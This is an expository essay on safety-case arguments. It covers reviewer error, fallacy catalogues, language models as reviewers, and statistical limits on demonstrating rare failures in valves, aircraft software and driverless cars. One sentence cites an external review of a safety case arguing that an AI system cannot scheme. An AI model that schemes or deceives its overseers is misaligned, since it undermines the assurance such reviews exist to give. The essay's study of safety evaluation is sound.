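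A colleague writing the counter-case might find that sand also affects the maintenance evidence. If staff check the valve by closing it only part of the way, so that gas keeps flowing, they would miss any sand that blocks the last few centimetres. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025) point out in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* that a tree diagram does not show how one factor can undermine several branches. The valve diagram would still show the tests and the maintenance records as separate supports, although the same sand had weakened both.

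### Evidence for the remedies

An author who has to write down doubts will plausibly find more of them, but there is little evidence beyond that. SCSC says the work it drew on does not typically offer reliable ways to reduce bias. It repeats the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's advice to recognise situations where mistakes are likely and to try harder to avoid them when the stakes are high.

Hawkins demonstrates his method on the insulin pump, but he does not compare authors who use it with authors who don't. He and his York colleagues had written in 2020 that a purely illustrative example has "no external validity", meaning it cannot show whether a method works elsewhere. Support for eliminative argumentation and Assurance 2.0 also comes mainly from reasoning and worked examples.

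A biased author can write a biased list of doubts. Hawkins sensibly tells authors to concentrate on significant challenges, since a long list of trivial ones would overwhelm the reader, but the author decides which are significant. Rushby's standard has a similar problem. Whoever wrote the valve's safety case could have sincerely believed that no new information would matter, because sand had never come up.

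Researchers could test the remedies by giving several teams the same design with hidden hazards. Some teams would write an ordinary safety case and others would write one with defeaters, and the researchers would count the hazards each team found. Habli and colleagues would prefer experiments in principle but think observational studies inside companies are more feasible. Such studies would also capture the commercial pressure to get a system approved, which volunteers in an experiment would not feel.

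## Why reviewers miss errors in safety arguments

Peter Wilkinson's defence of safety cases depends on the reviewer. If a competent regulator challenges the argument, it matters less that the author only looked for supporting evidence. On the Nimrod, QinetiQ signed off the work without reading the reports. That failure is easy to prevent, at least in principle, but it is harder to prevent a reviewer from reading everything and still missing the error.

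### What a reviewer has to do

Tim Kelly published a four-stage method for reviewing safety arguments in 2007, and SCSC's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) uses a version of it. The later stages take more effort and more knowledge of the system.

Reviewers first have to understand the argument, which means finding its claims, strategies, assumptions, context and evidence. SCSC says this too often takes "industrial archaeology". Reviewers then tend to comment on presentation, and a safety case can go through several rounds of such comments before anybody discusses whether the reasoning is right.

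In the second stage, the reviewer checks the argument's form, looking for claims with no supporting argument or evidence, evidence with no clear role, and circular reasoning. Software can do some of this checking. The hypothetical valve case would pass easily, because all three sub-claims have evidence and the argument isn't circular.

Next, the reviewer asks whether the author has stated enough for others to follow the reasoning. Authors usually know the system better than reviewers, and they skip steps that seem obvious. A reviewer can ask for more context, but only after noticing that some is missing. Someone who has never worked on a pipeline is unlikely to notice that the valve case omits what was in the test gas.

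The reviewer tries to defeat the argument only in the fourth stage. SCSC lists six things to check, including whether the evidence covers the whole claim and whether separate lines of evidence are independent. A claim can also be too narrow to be useful, such as "The system is safe on Tuesdays". The reviewer should then look for circumstances in which the premises are true but the conclusion is false. SCSC's example is the argument that a driver travelling at 80 miles per hour must be breaking the speed limit, which fails if the road is private.

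SCSC acknowledges that a reviewer needs extensive knowledge of the field to notice what an argument has left out. Anybody can think of the private road, but to think of sand in the valve example, a reviewer has to know that it can come up a pipeline with the gas.

SCSC also requires the reviewer to audit the evidence by confirming that each item exists and supports the claim above it. If the author claims that all hazards in the log are closed, the reviewer should check the log. Such an audit would have caught the open hazards on the Nimrod, but not necessarily the sand in the valve case, because the valve's test report is genuine.

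SCSC advises reviewers to stop when they cannot complete a stage, since an argument may look weak only because its author expressed it badly. This is sensible, but it leaves the most valuable work, trying to defeat the argument, until last, and a reviewer with a deadline and a badly written safety case may never reach it. Even reviewers who do reach it have no agreed standard for deciding whether the argument passes, because, as Rushby points out, there is no generally accepted way to assess an inductive argument.

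One partial remedy, which SCSC recommends, is for the organisation to review its own case before submitting it, using people who were not closely involved in writing it. These reviewers should imagine that they are responsible for accepting the system and ask what they would find unconvincing. SCSC observes that the people who know a system best are often the hardest to convince, but nobody consulted the engineers at RAF Kinloss, who knew the Nimrod well.

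### Too much to read

The safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, *LLMs as Judges*, 2025). If a reviewer spent only half an hour on each document, auditing the evidence would take about 200 hours, or five working weeks. A regulator with ten reviewers, each working 45 weeks a year, could audit the evidence for 90 such cases a year, but the reviewers would have no time left to read the arguments.

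These figures are illustrative. A real reviewer would sample the documents, but sampling only works if the reviewer can guess where the problem is. Regulators do fall behind, as the unfinished review at Buncefield shows.

### Evidence the reviewer cannot see

Several teams or companies may write different parts of a large safety case. GSN lets an author divide an argument into modules and publish only part of each one, to protect trade secrets or to keep the overall case readable. Another author can then cite a published claim without seeing the argument that supports it.

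Suppose the valve's manufacturer writes a module claiming that the valve fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, and the platform's operator cites it. Under SCSC's rules, the manufacturer should publish the relevant assumptions with the claim, but it can't publish an assumption that nobody noticed. By citing the claim, the operator asserts that the manufacturer's context matches its own. The manufacturer's test engineers know that the rig gas was clean and the operator's engineers know that the pipeline gas is not, but the reviewer may not know either fact.

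Rushby argued in 2015 that whoever defines a claim and whoever uses it must understand it in the same way, and he was not convinced that GSN ensured this. Tools did not check that the assumptions on the two sides agreed, and experts were still debating what a context box means.

### Two readers and 45 fallacies

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, tested how common faulty reasoning is in real safety cases. They found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow. Two of the researchers read each argument separately, noted any reasoning that looked faulty, and then met to decide which of their objections were right. They were judging the reasoning, so a fallacy in their count does not mean the system was unsafe.

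One case supported a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft flying over Europe. Another argued that a layer of clay in Switzerland would be stable enough to store radioactive waste for at least ten million years. The third was a preliminary study for a single safety case covering all the airspace of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation.

| Safety case | What they read | Reader A | Reader B | Different fallacies found | Found by both |
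|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced vertical separation | 9 pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Radioactive waste store | 22 pages of prose | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Whole European airspace | 2 pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |
| Total | | 27 | 26 | 45 | 8 |

(The table leaves out one objection to the waste store that reader A raised and both later rejected.)

The most common fault in the vertical separation case was evidence that was irrelevant to the claim it was meant to support. For example, one claim was that there was enough direct evidence that the design of flight crew training was valid. Three of the four premises for this claim were only that parts of the training programme had been specified, which doesn't show that the design was valid.

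The whole-airspace case argued that the airspace was safe because each region was safe. It did not address what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft over to a controller in the next. Both readers spotted this omission. The waste case stated that it treated uncertainties conservatively but gave no evidence for this.

The two readers found 45 fallacies between them but agreed on only 8. Either reader alone would have missed about two in five. In the vertical separation case, each found two examples of ambiguous or misleading language, but not the same two.

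The raw count somewhat overstates the disagreement because one faulty inference appears repeatedly in the vertical separation case. Reader A flagged it a few times and then ignored it, while reader B flagged every instance. Counting that inference once leaves 15 different problems. The readers had at most two of these in common, so their agreement is still poor.

There may also have been fallacies that neither reader found. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by taking two samples and counting the animals that appear in both, and the same method gives a rough estimate here. For the whole-airspace case, it gives 10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20 fallacies. The readers found 14, so both would have missed six in two pages of diagrams. The method assumes that the readers worked independently and that every fallacy was equally easy to spot. If some were hard for both readers to spot, the true number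 is higher.

This small study used two readers to get a fuller list of fallacies, not to measure agreement. The readers expected to find fallacies, and neither was an expert on air traffic or nuclear waste. Experts might agree more often, but they might also share more blind spots, as nearly everyone working on the Nimrod did.

A second reviewer is worth having, but it matters how the two divide the work. For example, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes two outside reviewers who examined separate branches of the argument and then criticised each other's findings.

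Greenwell and colleagues also compiled a list of 33 fallacies for safety professionals with no training in logic. They took the relevant fallacies from five general catalogues and sorted them into eight groups by the kind of argument they appear in. A reviewer checking a statistical argument, for example, can look up the mathematical fallacies without learning the rest.

The catalogue of fallacies leaves out wishful thinking, because nobody would write it down explicitly, and is based on the assumption that people writing safety arguments do not set out to deceive. Both decisions are reasonable for a catalogue of this kind. But a reviewer looking only for fallacies would not be looking for a deliberate omission, such as the one Haddon-Cave found in BAE's work on the Nimrod.

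Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials in which students and professional engineers, some with the list and some without, would try to pick out the fallacious arguments from a set. Such trials could measure how often people miss known flaws, which the original study could not. More than a decade later, Habli and colleagues still found very little research that evaluated safety case methods, so any figure for how many errors human reviewers catch deserves little trust.

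### Two fallacies in the valve case

The valve case contains at least two of the 33 fallacies. One is the unrepresentative sample, because the author tested the valve 2,000 times in clean gas but drew a conclusion about a pipeline that may carry sand.

The other error is arguing from ignorance, or treating a lack of evidence against a claim as evidence for it. The author listed three ways the valve could fail. The top claim follows only if there are no others, and the author never described a search for more. Greenwell and colleagues would accept the argument if the author had searched thoroughly and found none.

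A careful reader with no engineering background could find the second fallacy, because the text gives the list of three without describing the search. The same reader would probably miss the first, because "2,000 closures of identical valves on a test rig" looks fine to anyone who doesn't know about the gas. A logician and a platform engineer might therefore each find one fallacy and miss the other, much as Greenwell's readers did.

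### Do diagrams help?

Diagrams may make a safety argument look sounder than it is. In a paper on reviewing safety arguments through dialogue, Yuan and Kelly give an example of a GSN diagram in which the claim "Hazard H1 cannot occur" rests on two boxes, one for formal analysis and one for extensive testing. A reader can't tell from the diagram whether the analysts and the testers relied on the same model of the system. If they did, one mistake could undermine both supports, even though they look independent. The testers also found only that the hazard did not occur in their tests, which doesn't show that it cannot occur.

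Greenwell's results are only weak evidence against diagrams. The readers found 43 fallacies in 11 pages of GSN and only two in 22 pages of prose, and they agreed that the prose case was the most compelling. But the two GSN cases were preliminary, and the systems were very different. The diagrams may also have made fallacies easier to find. With the training claim, a reader could see four boxes under one claim and ask what each contributed. The same non sequitur might have gone unnoticed if it had been spread over two pages of prose.

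SCSC similarly argues in GSN's favour that a reviewer should need very little effort to understand an argument drawn in the notation. That saves time in the first stage of Kelly's method and makes the second easier, but it helps much less in the fourth, where the reviewer needs to know things the diagram doesn't show.

### Does formal logic help?

Rushby wants authors to separate the reasoning in an argument from its subject matter, as logicians do. Anyone who accepts A, and accepts that A implies B, has to accept B, whatever A and B are about. He regrets the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's influence on safety cases. Toulmin wrote in the 1950s about arguments in fields such as ethics, where people may not agree on the premises. Rushby accepts that ordinary logic needs adjusting for arguments that fall short of proof, but he does not want to abandon it.

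Separating the reasoning from the premises would let a computer check the reasoning while people concentrate on the premises. In the valve example, the top claim follows from the three sub-claims only if the valve can fail in no other way, so a logic checker would reject the argument until the author added that premise. A reviewer could then ask who had looked for a fourth way. Similarly, the vertical separation case would have needed an explicit premise that a training programme's design is valid if the programme has been specified, which few people would sign.

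But a logic checker accepts any premise. The valve argument could include the premise that 2,000 closures on the rig without a failure imply that parts rarely break in service. The argument would then be valid but still wrong about sand. Greenwell and colleagues left errors of formal logic out of their list partly because machines can check purely deductive arguments. The faults they found in real cases were mostly irrelevant premises, vague language and missing evidence, and to find these, someone has to think about what the words mean.

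Mallory Graydon, a safety researcher at NASA, doubts that automation can do this part of the work. In their slides *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) argue that the thinking is the hard part of an assurance argument and that nobody can automate it. Formal logic can't replace that thinking either. Translating an argument into symbols could even make errors harder to catch, if the platform engineers who know about the gas can no longer read it.

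### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read 500 pages in minutes, so it is an obvious tool to try when reviewers are short of time. Researchers have used models to suggest defeaters and to judge whole arguments.

*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) describes an evaluation of 171 defeaters that a language model wrote about two real systems, a car's adaptive cruise control and the equipment that protects the Large Hadron Collider. About 52 per cent said concretely what was wrong, where, and why it mattered. About 5 per cent were irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair. In a separate study, eight practitioners used the tool while working on assurance cases and adopted about 32 per cent of its suggestions. People and the model each found defeaters that the other missed, so the model helped in the same way as Greenwell's second reader.

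Viger argues that a model's mistakes in suggesting defeaters are fairly harmless, because a spurious defeater creates false doubt, not false confidence. That is true of any one suggestion, but an author who has answered 30 machine-written doubts may feel that none are left, even if the model missed an important one. Engineers who reject two of every three suggestions may also start to skim them.

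Judging the quality of a defeater is hard. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, examined how two safety experts had scored the same set. The experts gave each defeater separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for how well it explained the "what", the "where" and the "why". For the cruise control system, they gave the same "why" score to 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56 per cent. Because both gave mostly top marks, chance alone would have produced about 57 per cent agreement.

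Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for chance agreement. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides the result by the largest possible improvement over chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The experts' scores ranged from −0.02 to 0.44 across the two systems.

Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to do the scoring. Its average F1 score, which accounts for both wrong and missed labels, was 0.84. However, they trained it on the defeaters on which the experts had agreed, which are presumably the easier ones. The program also predicts how experts would rate a defeater's wording and cannot check whether the problem described exists.

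Yu and colleagues asked four language models to review four published assurance cases using Kelly's stages. The cases included one for a pump that gives patients painkillers and one for part of a self-driving car. Each model scored each case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). The averages all fell between 2.5 and 3.75, but the models barely agreed on individual scores. A version of kappa for several raters ranged from −0.16 to 0.15.

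The models found some real problems. For example, DeepSeek-R1 noticed that nothing supported the claim "Overinfusion is mitigated" in the pump's safety case. But all four models sometimes invented things, such as parts of the argument that did not exist. They also failed to list every duplicated label when told to, which a short script could do. Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of the errors in each case, so they could not calculate how many the models missed. Instead, one assessor rated how informative, coherent and useful the reviews were, but a review can rate well on all three and still miss a fatal flaw.

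Those models came out between May 2024 and May 2025, and newer ones are better at checking form. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) tested a language model on small argument diagrams with planted defects, such as missing fields and circular support, and the model found nearly all of them. It also wrongly flagged 11 of the 112 correct diagrams (about 10 per cent), and gave different verdicts on 6.2 per cent of the correct diagrams when asked the same question three times.

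A false alarm rate of 10 per cent per diagram is tolerable when a diagram has three to ten boxes. The cruise control case has 317 boxes, equivalent to roughly 32 diagrams of ten boxes each. At the same rate, a model would produce about three false objections to a flawless case, and would have about a 4 per cent chance of producing none. A human reviewer could dismiss three bad objections in an afternoon, but a company that let the model alone decide whether to accept the case would almost always reject a flawless one.

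The model raised false objections to 13.8 per cent of the diagrams that contained exceptions, against 5.6 per cent of the others. Sometimes it treated a premise that blocks an argument as one that supports it. Defeaters are premises that block an argument, so authors who record their doubts as defeaters may get more false alarms than authors who leave them out.

Finding a circular argument is also much easier than finding a bad inference. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) describes how researchers altered scientific papers so that the reasoning no longer held, then compared automatic reviews of the altered and original versions. They concluded that the automatic reviewers could not assess the logic of the research on their own. The experiment used scientific papers and older systems, but it tested a skill close to the one needed for Kelly's fourth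 stage.

Graydon and Lehman surveyed the field in 2025 and found 14 works on using language models for assurance arguments, eight of which studied how well the models performed. They thought none had shown that the idea works. Some researchers had tested the models on notation, although the answers are in online manuals. Others had checked whether a model could reproduce defeaters that people had already found. A model fully matched more than half of the human defeaters for 58 statements about the Large Hadron Collider. But the examples in such studies came from papers older than the models' training data, so that data may have included them.

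Graydon and Lehman also point out that checking a model's review is a different task from reviewing a safety case, and that nobody knows how well people check such reviews. A reviewer who starts with a fluent list of objections may check the list and never read the argument. Graydon and Lehman want researchers to study this experimentally, and to compare the models with simpler aids as well as with unaided people. They suggest a checklist of common defeaters. Greenwell's 33 fallacies would be a reasonable starting point for one.

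## Why testing cannot confirm that a severe failure is very rare

Even if the valve case dealt with the sand and the test rig used the same gas as the pipeline, 2,000 closures would be too few to support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 demands. A more careful reviewer or a better diagram would not change that.

### How many tests are enough

If a valve fails on each demand with probability *p*, it works with probability 1 − *p*. If the demands are independent of each other, it works on all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 99 per cent confidence, testers choose *n* so that a valve exactly at the claimed limit would have only a 1 per cent chance of getting through:

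(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.01, so *n* = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − *p*), or about 4.6 / *p*

For a limit of 1 in 10,000, this comes to about 46,000 closures, 23 times the 2,000 that the valve's author ran. For 95 per cent confidence, the number needed is about 3 / *p*, or 30,000 closures. By the same rule, 2,000 closures can support 95 per cent confidence that the valve fails less than once in about 670 demands.

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) contains tables of such figures for engineers. The first three rows below match those tables, and the last row applies the same rule to the target for critical aircraft systems.

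| Claimed limit | Testing without a failure, 95% confidence | Testing without a failure, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands | 4,600 demands |
| 1 failure in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands | 46,000 demands |
| 1 failure in 100 million hours | 300 million hours (34,000 years) | 460 million hours (52,000 years) |
| 1 failure in 1 billion hours | 3 billion hours (340,000 years) | 4.6 billion hours (525,000 years) |

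A failure during the test increases the amount of testing needed. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a test of the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The utility wanted to show with 99 per cent confidence that the software failed on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, which takes 4,603 demands without a failure. With one failure, the total rises to 6,636. The valve's limit is ten times stricter, so its test would need about 66,000 closures if one of them failed.

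That total assumes that nobody changes the system after the failure. In practice, a regulator would insist on a repair, and the obvious rule is then to restart the same test from zero. Littlewood and Wright point out that this rule ignores the evidence from the first failure. A company that could keep retaking the test would also pass eventually, however poor its system. They propose that the earlier the failure, the longer the next test should be. After a failure on the first demand, the repaired software would have to survive 6,634 more, but after a failure on the 4,602nd it would need to survive only 2,033. These figures do not allow for the possibility that the repair introduces a worse fault.

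Testing could feasibly demonstrate a limit of 1 in 10,000 for the valve. If a rig can close and reopen a valve every five minutes, 46,000 closures take about 160 days, though the testers would probably wear out several valves. Observing that many closures in real emergencies, at two a year, would take 23,000 years.

### A billion hours

Aircraft systems are much harder to test. The usual requirement for a critical system on a civil airliner is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this is less extravagant than it sounds. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft would fly about 100 million hours in 30 years, so even at that failure rate, each critical system would have about a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophic failure somewhere in the fleet, and each aircraft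 has many such systems. Even if a system never failed in those 30 years, the fleet would have flown only about 2 per cent of the hours needed for 99 per cent confidence that the system met the requirement.

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered whether faster testing could help. It can if the system gets inputs rarely and a tester can supply them quickly, as with the valve. But a flight control computer handles about ten inputs a second in normal use, so a tester can't supply them much faster.

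Butler and Finelli also considered reliability growth models. Engineers using these models fix each bug as it appears, plot the falling failure rate, and extend the curve. In one experimental program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent over six bug fixes. Butler and Finelli extended that trend and found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a typical aircraft target. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years at normal running speed. The bugs that cause the most failures show up first, so each later one takes longer to find and fixing it improves the software less.

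Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem from a different direction. Their method is Bayesian, meaning that it starts with an observer's beliefs about the failure rate and updates them with the test results. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the rate and sees *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another *t* hours without one is:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run for a given time without failing has even odds of running that long again without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, its chance of surviving another million is about 1 in 1,000. To have even odds of surviving another billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours in testing without failing.

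The equivalent calculation for the valve is more encouraging. After 2,000 successful closures, the chance that it works on all 50 demands in its 25-year life is about 98 per cent. The author's claim implies at least 99.5 per cent, so the tests leave nearly five times as much risk as the claim allows. The prediction is still useful, and Littlewood and Wright prefer this kind because 99 per cent confidence in a limit doesn't give the probability that the system will get through the next year.

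Regulators have handled the limits of testing in different ways. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the aviation guidelines of the time treated software failure rates as impossible to estimate well enough, and relied on good development practice and documentation instead. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, a senior official at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, admitting that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified. Britain's nuclear regulator was more cautious and never assumed that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from a separate system.

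Ashmore, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, thinks engineers can give up on measuring software reliability too easily. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), he argues that they can measure it in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini objected to being cited for a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing is practical. They also noted that requirements were getting stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was to fail on no more than 1 in a billion demands, a requirement a hundred times stricter than that for the earlier Sizewell B plant.

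### What the calculation takes for granted

All these figures assume ideal testing. Ladkin and Littlewood list the conditions this requires and warn that engineers who simply plug in their operating hours will usually get a wrong answer.

The tests have to match real use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that inputs must occur with identical frequencies in both, because near matches can hide a fault. In some software, a particular combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode, in which the software stops doing its normal job. If that combination never occurred in the old application but occasionally occurs in the new one, years of good records from the old one will not reveal the problem. People comparing the two may also not know which conditions matter. In one assessment, the developers assured the assessors that their software did not depend on satellite navigation signals, but it soon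 stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

The trials have to be independent, so that one result doesn't affect the next. A valve that closes every five minutes on a test rig has no time to stick, whereas one on a platform may sit still for six months. The 46,000 closures might therefore test only a recently exercised valve. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the statistics to cases where one failure makes another more likely, but an assessor still has to know enough about the system to suspect such a link.

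Testers also have to recognise every failure. A valve that stays open is easy to notice, but it is harder to notice one that closes in 31 seconds instead of 30 or lets a little gas through. Software testers need an "oracle", a way of deciding whether each output is correct. According to Littlewood and Strigini, faster computers had made it feasible by 2011 to run enormous numbers of simulated tests, so doubts about the oracle and the test equipment mattered more than the number of runs.

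Finally, the system must not change. After a change such as a new seal or a software update, the old tests still apply only if somebody can argue that the change did no harm. The reactor test came unusually close to meeting the conditions because the utility had a simulator that everyone agreed was realistic, and real demands would be so far apart that one could hardly affect the next.

### Starting with good reasons for confidence

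An observer with no opinion about the failure rate is rather unrealistic, because engineers know who designed a system, how it was checked, and how similar products performed. This knowledge should reduce the testing needed.

Littlewood and Strigini calculated how confident an observer must be in a system before testing to conclude afterwards that it is very reliable. In one of their examples, a system runs for 1,000 hours without failing. To conclude that it has a 50 per cent chance of lasting a million hours, the observer must have put that chance at 46 per cent before the test, so the test raised it by only four percentage points.

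They doubted that other evidence could justify such strong beliefs. If a development method has produced ten ultra-reliable systems in ten attempts, an observer with no other information should put the chance that the next one falls short at 1 in 12, or about 8 per cent, and few methods have close to ten confirmed successes. Mathematical proofs can show that software matches its specification, but the specification may leave out something about the world, such as sand. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but in their view not by the several orders of magnitude required.

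Ordinary Bayesian methods are also difficult to use in practice because they require a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Hardly anyone has such detailed beliefs, so analysts tend to choose a convenient prior. When the data contain few or no failures, that choice can determine the answer.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version that Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply to driverless cars, the assessor states a goal *ε* and a confidence *θ* that the system meets it. The method then searches every prior consistent with that statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable result. After *n* trials without a failure, the assessor can be at least this confident that the failure probability is no worse than *p*, where *p* is a weaker limit than *ε*:

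*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

In the worst case, a good system only just meets the goal, and a bad one is only just worse than *p*. A much worse system would probably have failed during the test, so the least favourable assumption is that the bad system fails rarely enough to pass.

Suppose the valve's engineers are 90 per cent confident, from the design and earlier models, that it fails on fewer than 1 in 100,000 demands. Reaching 99 per cent confidence in the weaker claim that it fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 then takes about 27,000 closures instead of 46,000. The actual 2,000 closures raise their confidence in that claim from 90 per cent to only about 91.5 per cent, so nearly all of it still comes from their opinion of the design.

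The method is an improvement because it prevents an assessor from making unjustified assumptions about the shape of the prior. It cannot show whether the original 90 per cent was reasonable, so a reviewer should spend more time on that figure than on the formula. The method also can't support a claim stricter than the goal, however long the test. Zhao and colleagues warn that the worst prior for estimating confidence in a limit is not the worst one for estimating the average failure rate, and an assessor who uses one in place of the other will err towards optimism. The next section covers a further problem, the chance that the whole argument is unsound.

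### Two valves instead of one

If a single valve cannot meet the target, the operator could fit two in a row, so that gas keeps flowing only if both fail. The operator could establish with 460 closures of each valve that it fails once in 100 demands. The two together would then fail once in 10,000 demands, but only if they fail independently.

Suppose instead that the valves fail only when a restart has stirred up sand, which happens on one demand in 50, and that each valve then has an even chance of jamming. Each still fails once in 100 demands overall. But both jam on a quarter of the sandy demands, or once in 200 demands overall, which is fifty times as often as the operator calculated. Neither valve affects the other, but they fail together because the same demands are hard for both.

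Software engineers have tried the same idea by having separate teams write versions of a program and using the majority output. Butler and Finelli work through an example with three versions, each wrong on one input in a million. If the errors are independent, two or more versions are wrong on the same input about three times in a trillion, so at one input a second the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the chance of failure in any hour could be from zero to about 1 per cent.

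Knight and Leveson (the same Leveson who criticises safety cases) tested this assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Other researchers disputed some of these experiments, but several found the same thing. Littlewood and Strigini explain that, as in the sand example, some inputs are harder than others, so a failure in one version is a sign that the next is more likely to fail too. They accept that several versions are better than one, but by less than multiplying their failure probabilities implies.

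A company might test its own versions to try to show that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. If the company ran them for 100 years, it would most likely never see a joint failure. It might then conclude that the versions were independent and claim that the system was hundreds of times more reliable than it really was.

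Littlewood and Rushby suggested a more promising arrangement, in which a complicated channel does the full job and a second is so simple that it may contain no faults. The chance that both fail is no more than the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second is imperfect. If the first fails once in 1,000 demands and the second has a 1 per cent chance of containing any fault, the pair fails at most once in 100,000 demands. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes this calculation as pure arithmetic that any engineer can do. The hard part is justifying the 1 per cent, and an assessor who has misunderstood the hazard may be wrong about both channels.

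### Driverless cars

Driverless cars now have enough operating experience to show what such experience can and cannot establish. In 2016 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, estimated how far they would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, so by the 3 / *p* rule a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it is at least as safe. That distance seemed far out of reach even in 2020, when Zhao and colleagues put the total for Waymo, the Google sister company that runs driverless taxis, at just over 20 million miles on public roads.

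Waymo reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. The counts in the table follow from its published differences and percentages.

| Crashes involving | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
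| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

A gap of 3 against 58 is far too large to be luck. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile over an earlier 50 million miles. It comes from IIHS, an insurers' institute that Waymo lists among its research partners. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than the average driver on the streets where they operate.

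The figures for individual cities need more careful reading. Waymo lists a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta because it had none there. But its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles in the city, and human drivers would have had about two serious crashes over that distance. A fleet no better than human drivers would have about a 15 per cent chance of having none.

Deaths are rarer still. At RAND's rate, human drivers would have caused only about three fatal accidents in 271 million miles, so Waymo has just reached the distance at which a record without deaths would be informative. One fatal accident would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo's main comparison counts deaths and serious injuries together, so it can't show by itself whether the fleet meets RAND's condition. RAND's rate also covers the whole country, whereas Waymo's human benchmarks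 leave out motorways.

The amount of testing needed also depends on how confident the developer is beforehand. Zhao and colleagues imagine a company that wants its cars to be 100 times safer than human drivers. If the company is 90 per cent confident before road testing that it has met this goal, it needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95 per cent confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. If it is only 10 per cent confident, it needs 476 million. By the same formula, 271 million miles without a death would make the company more than 99 per cent confident in the first case, but only about 67 per cent confident in the second.

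Nobody can demonstrate the company's goal itself by driving, because by RAND's method that would take about 27.5 billion miles without a death. Waymo had driven over 220 million miles up to March (Quartz, 2026), and its fleet has recently been adding about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, reaching 27.5 billion miles would take more than a century.

The cars would also have to stay the same for that long. Zhao and colleagues calculate what happens when a company updates its software, or moves to a new city, after 69 million miles without a death. If it is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full. With 99 per cent confidence, the new version needs another 19 million miles, and with 80 per cent it needs about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the first version's 69 million because the company began 90 per cent confident that the first version met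 its goal, and it is less confident about the second. Waymo's total covers years of operation in several cities, and Quartz adds that its cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. How much the record supports the next version in the next city depends on how similar they are to the earlier ones, which has to be argued from other evidence.

The quality of the records also matters. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that decides whether a driverless car should carry on or brake. Its log might show four mistakes in 50,000 decisions without separating needless braking from missed hazards. They prove that such coarse records can lead an assessor to dangerously overrate the monitor, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

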